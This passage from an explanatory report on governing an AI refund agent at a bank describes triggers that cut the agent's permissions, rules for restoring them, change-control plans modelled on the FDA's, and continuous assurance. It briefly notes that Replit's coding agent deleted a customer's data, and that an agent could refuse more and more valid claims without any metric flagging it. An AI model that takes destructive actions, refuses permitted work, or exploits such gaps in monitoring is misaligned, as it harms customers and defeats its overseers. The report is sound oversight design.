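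Passing a stage doesn't oblige the bank to start the next one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats an agent's allowed autonomy as depending on how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. If the head of refunds doesn't want to answer for unapproved £100 payments, the bank can keep the agent's limit at £25 however well the agent performs.

Criteria like these appear mainly in research proposals. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander's AI laboratory propose requiring documented human approval, stress tests, rollback controls and a time limit before an agent gains authority. But they state that their paper isn't evidence that Santander runs such a system. Legal 500 reports that UK Finance published a collection of emerging good practice in November 2026, which doesn't prescribe a single model for firms.

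A few organisations have tightened their terms. Utah's AI office did so while physicians were still reviewing every prescription renewal, whereas Replit separated development databases from live ones only after its coding agent had deleted a customer's data.

### Narrowing permissions automatically

The bank can't wait for a meeting when the agent starts to go wrong. It should write the triggers into the policy layer beforehand:

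- If the ledger posts a refund above any limit, the layer blocks all the agent's payments.
- If refunds for one type of fee triple within an hour, claims about that fee go to staff.
- If staff find three wrong decisions in a week's sample of 350, the agent returns to the previous stage.
- If the supplier's replies carry an unfamiliar model version, staff approve every refund.
- If the log storage fails, payments wait until it works again.

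The second trigger resembles the "circuit breakers" in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, which lower an agent's authority only for the category of incident it keeps getting wrong. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also works by type of task. It automatically lowers an agent's autonomy by one level if a metric crosses its threshold in repeated tests or live results, as might happen after a model upgrade.

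The bank has to consider false alarms when it chooses each threshold. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would reach three errors in a week's sample about once in three and a half years. If its error rate rose to 2%, it would have a 97% chance of reaching three errors in the first week. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the chance in any one week would be only about 26%, so the bank would probably need two or three weeks to notice the rise.

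A lower ceiling has to apply to refunds already in the queue. Suppose the policy layer allows a £90 refund at 10:00 and holds it in an outbox for an hour, and a trigger cuts the ceiling to £25 at 10:30. Unless the layer checks again, the refund goes out at 11:00 under a permission that no longer exists. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and attaches it to every approval. Just before an action takes effect, the software checks the number and rejects the approval if the number has changed.

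Narrowing an agent's permissions also creates work for staff. If the ceiling falls from £100 to £25, staff must handle up to 1,100 more claims a day. At six minutes each, these would take up to 110 hours, or 19 reviewers. *HAIF* recommends demoting an agent immediately when a team lacks the capacity to check its work, but at the refund bank this would lengthen the queue that caused the problem. The bank needs trained staff it can call on who practise regularly. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want organisations to measure reviewers' competence before automation and retest it periodically, since an analyst who hasn't decided a case for years can't properly review an agent's decisions.

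### Restoring permissions

Under *HAIF*, any team member can demote an agent without formal approval, much as the refund bank's analyst can block refunds before she calls anyone. Restoring the permission should take longer. Staff should first find the cause of the problem, and the repaired agent should pass new tests. Then the executive who approved the permission and the risk department should both agree to restore it.

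The bank might make an exception for failures unrelated to the agent's decisions. If the log storage breaks for ten minutes, refunds could resume automatically when it returns. Shajari's system can restore authority automatically when the evidence for it becomes sound again, within a limit that a person has set. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are stricter and say that no agent should gain authority automatically. Their rule seems better for anything that casts doubt on the agent's judgement, because a week without problems may mean only that the difficult claims stopped arriving.

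### Changes that reopen the decision

Some changes should send the file back to its signatories even if no trigger has fired.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Any result that depended on the old model's decisions | All tests except direct tests of the policy layer |
| Edited prompt | The error rate and the escalation of difficult cases | Test cases and escalation |
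| New tool | The limits and the stop control | Limits, rollback and drills |
| New supplier | Everything, including access to records and notice of updates | All tests, and a review of the contract |
| New customer group | The error rate and escalation for those customers | Test cases and escalation, with their own claims |
| New law or rule | The bank's authority to give the permission | A legal review, then any tests it affects |

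The bank may not know that a supplier has changed its model. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that an upgrade can alter an automated system's results without triggering an alert, because no individual component has broken. The FCA recommends that firms consider stronger contractual rights to notice of updates, according to Mondaq. The bank should also run a fixed set of old claims every night, in case the notice doesn't come.

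If the bank applied the table literally, correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would trigger a new round of tests. Staff would soon stop correcting mistakes, or correct them without reporting it. The bank therefore needs a way to approve some minor changes in advance.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a procedure for medical devices that use AI. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can authorise a device and its defined future changes together. According to National Law Review, AI software may need repeated adjustments, and without such a plan its maker might have to apply for approval each time. The final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

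*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three parts of a plan:

- a description of the modifications that the maker may carry out
- a protocol for making and testing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker can then carry out covered changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

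The maker of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The new version also had to show non-inferiority within patient subgroups, meaning it was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

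The original targets matter because non-inferiority tests alone permit a slow decline. Suppose the refund bank let each update be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the last. Five updates could raise the agent's error rate from 0.2% to 0.7%, even though each had passed. The bank should compare every update with the original target as well as with the previous version.

### Whether the plans would suit an agent

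The refund bank could write a similar plan covering, for example, corrections to the prompt's wording, new fees that work like existing ones, and minor releases of the same model. The plan would set the tests for each change, such as 1,260 new claims with at most two errors for a model release and a much shorter check for a spelling correction. It would exclude new tools, new customer groups and higher limits.

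The FDA's procedure doesn't fully carry over, because the FDA is an outside authority that can reject a manufacturer's plan, while the bank would be approving its own. The bank's risk department would have to act as the regulator, and it is less independent than the FDA.

The bank also controls less of its system than a device maker does. *AEGIS* notes that medical devices with AI are generally locked after authorisation and change only when the maker changes them. The bank's supplier may update or retire a model on its own schedule. Fibresolve also answers only one diagnostic question, while an agent chooses among tools and replies, so the effects of a new prompt are harder to list beforehand.

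The EU has a related provision for high-risk AI. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes a provider defined during the first conformity assessment don't require a new one. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, so a vague one might let through changes that nobody had properly considered.

The idea seems useful for routine maintenance of an agent with fixed permissions, but it shouldn't cover widening those permissions. A plan to raise the ceiling to £250 after six good months would commit the bank before it knew who was claiming £250, why, or what fraud had appeared in the meantime.

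### One approval or continuous assurance

Approving an agent at a fixed date lets named people examine a particular version, gives opponents time to object, and lets a supervisor see later what the signatories knew. But the agent and its surroundings keep changing after they sign. The Paypers reports that, in the FCA's view, agentic systems need continuous, conditional assurance.

Shajari's system gives one precise version of this idea. It separates two properties of evidence that a signed file tends to run together. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

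Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The bank's test on 1,260 claims may remain a perfectly good record of what happened in February. If the fee system changes its format in May, the record is still valid but may no longer be applicable.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its firm tested in ordinary markets. After a severe disruption, the agent, its tools and its credentials are unchanged, but it is working in conditions the tests did not cover. The system can respond by cutting the agent's position limits, requiring human approval or restricting the agent to making recommendations.

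Continuous assurance software reacts only to what it measures. If nobody tracks wrongful refusals, the agent can refuse more and more valid claims without any indicator showing a problem. There is also a risk that nobody feels responsible for a permission that software renews every minute. Shajari's evidence doesn't settle these concerns, because it comes from tests in a single simulated trading setting. The tests show that the software followed its rules, but they don't show that it would prevent harm in a bank.

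The two approaches work best together if they have different powers. People should set the widest permission the agent can ever have, and software should be able to reduce it at any time but never exceed it. Shajari writes this condition as

*A*ₑ ⪯ *A*,

where *A* is the ceiling on authority that a person has declared, *A*ₑ is the authority the agent currently has, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The refund bank's permission would still expire on 31 August, because people need to reconsider from time to time whether the software is measuring the right things.

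### Paperwork and delay

A bank can complete every part of this process without learning anything. Someone who fills in the same file repeatedly will probably copy most of it from the previous version. According to National Law Review, the FCA does not want firms to treat human oversight as a box-ticking exercise.

But too little process may be the more common fault. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy. In their LinkedIn poll of finance professionals, 88% said they had no working governance framework for agents, though the respondents were self-selected and may not be representative.

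The bank can check whether its approval process has become a formality by counting the requests that reviewers refused, narrowed or sent back. If they have approved 30 requests in a row unchanged, the risk department could test whether signatories are reading the results by submitting a request with a planted flaw, such as test results from before the last model update.

Delay also harms customers, and the file should record how much. If staff take a day longer than the agent to pay a refund, the staged release delays 1,700 refunds a day during the 30 days of stage 1 and 1,100 a day during the 60 days of stage 2, about 117,000 in total. Most of these customers will barely notice, but some will go overdrawn. The bank can reduce the harm by moving claims from customers with low balances to the front of the queue.

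The delay caused by testing justifies dropping tests that add little evidence, but not skipping the stop test, which takes an afternoon, or the £25 stage, which gives about 36,000 customers faster refunds while the bank tests larger ones. Delay can do more harm when a hospital agent renews prescriptions for patients who can't easily see a doctor, because a long wait may leave someone without medicine. Even there, the hospital should shorten the stages or start with the safest drugs before it gives up any test that can block the change.
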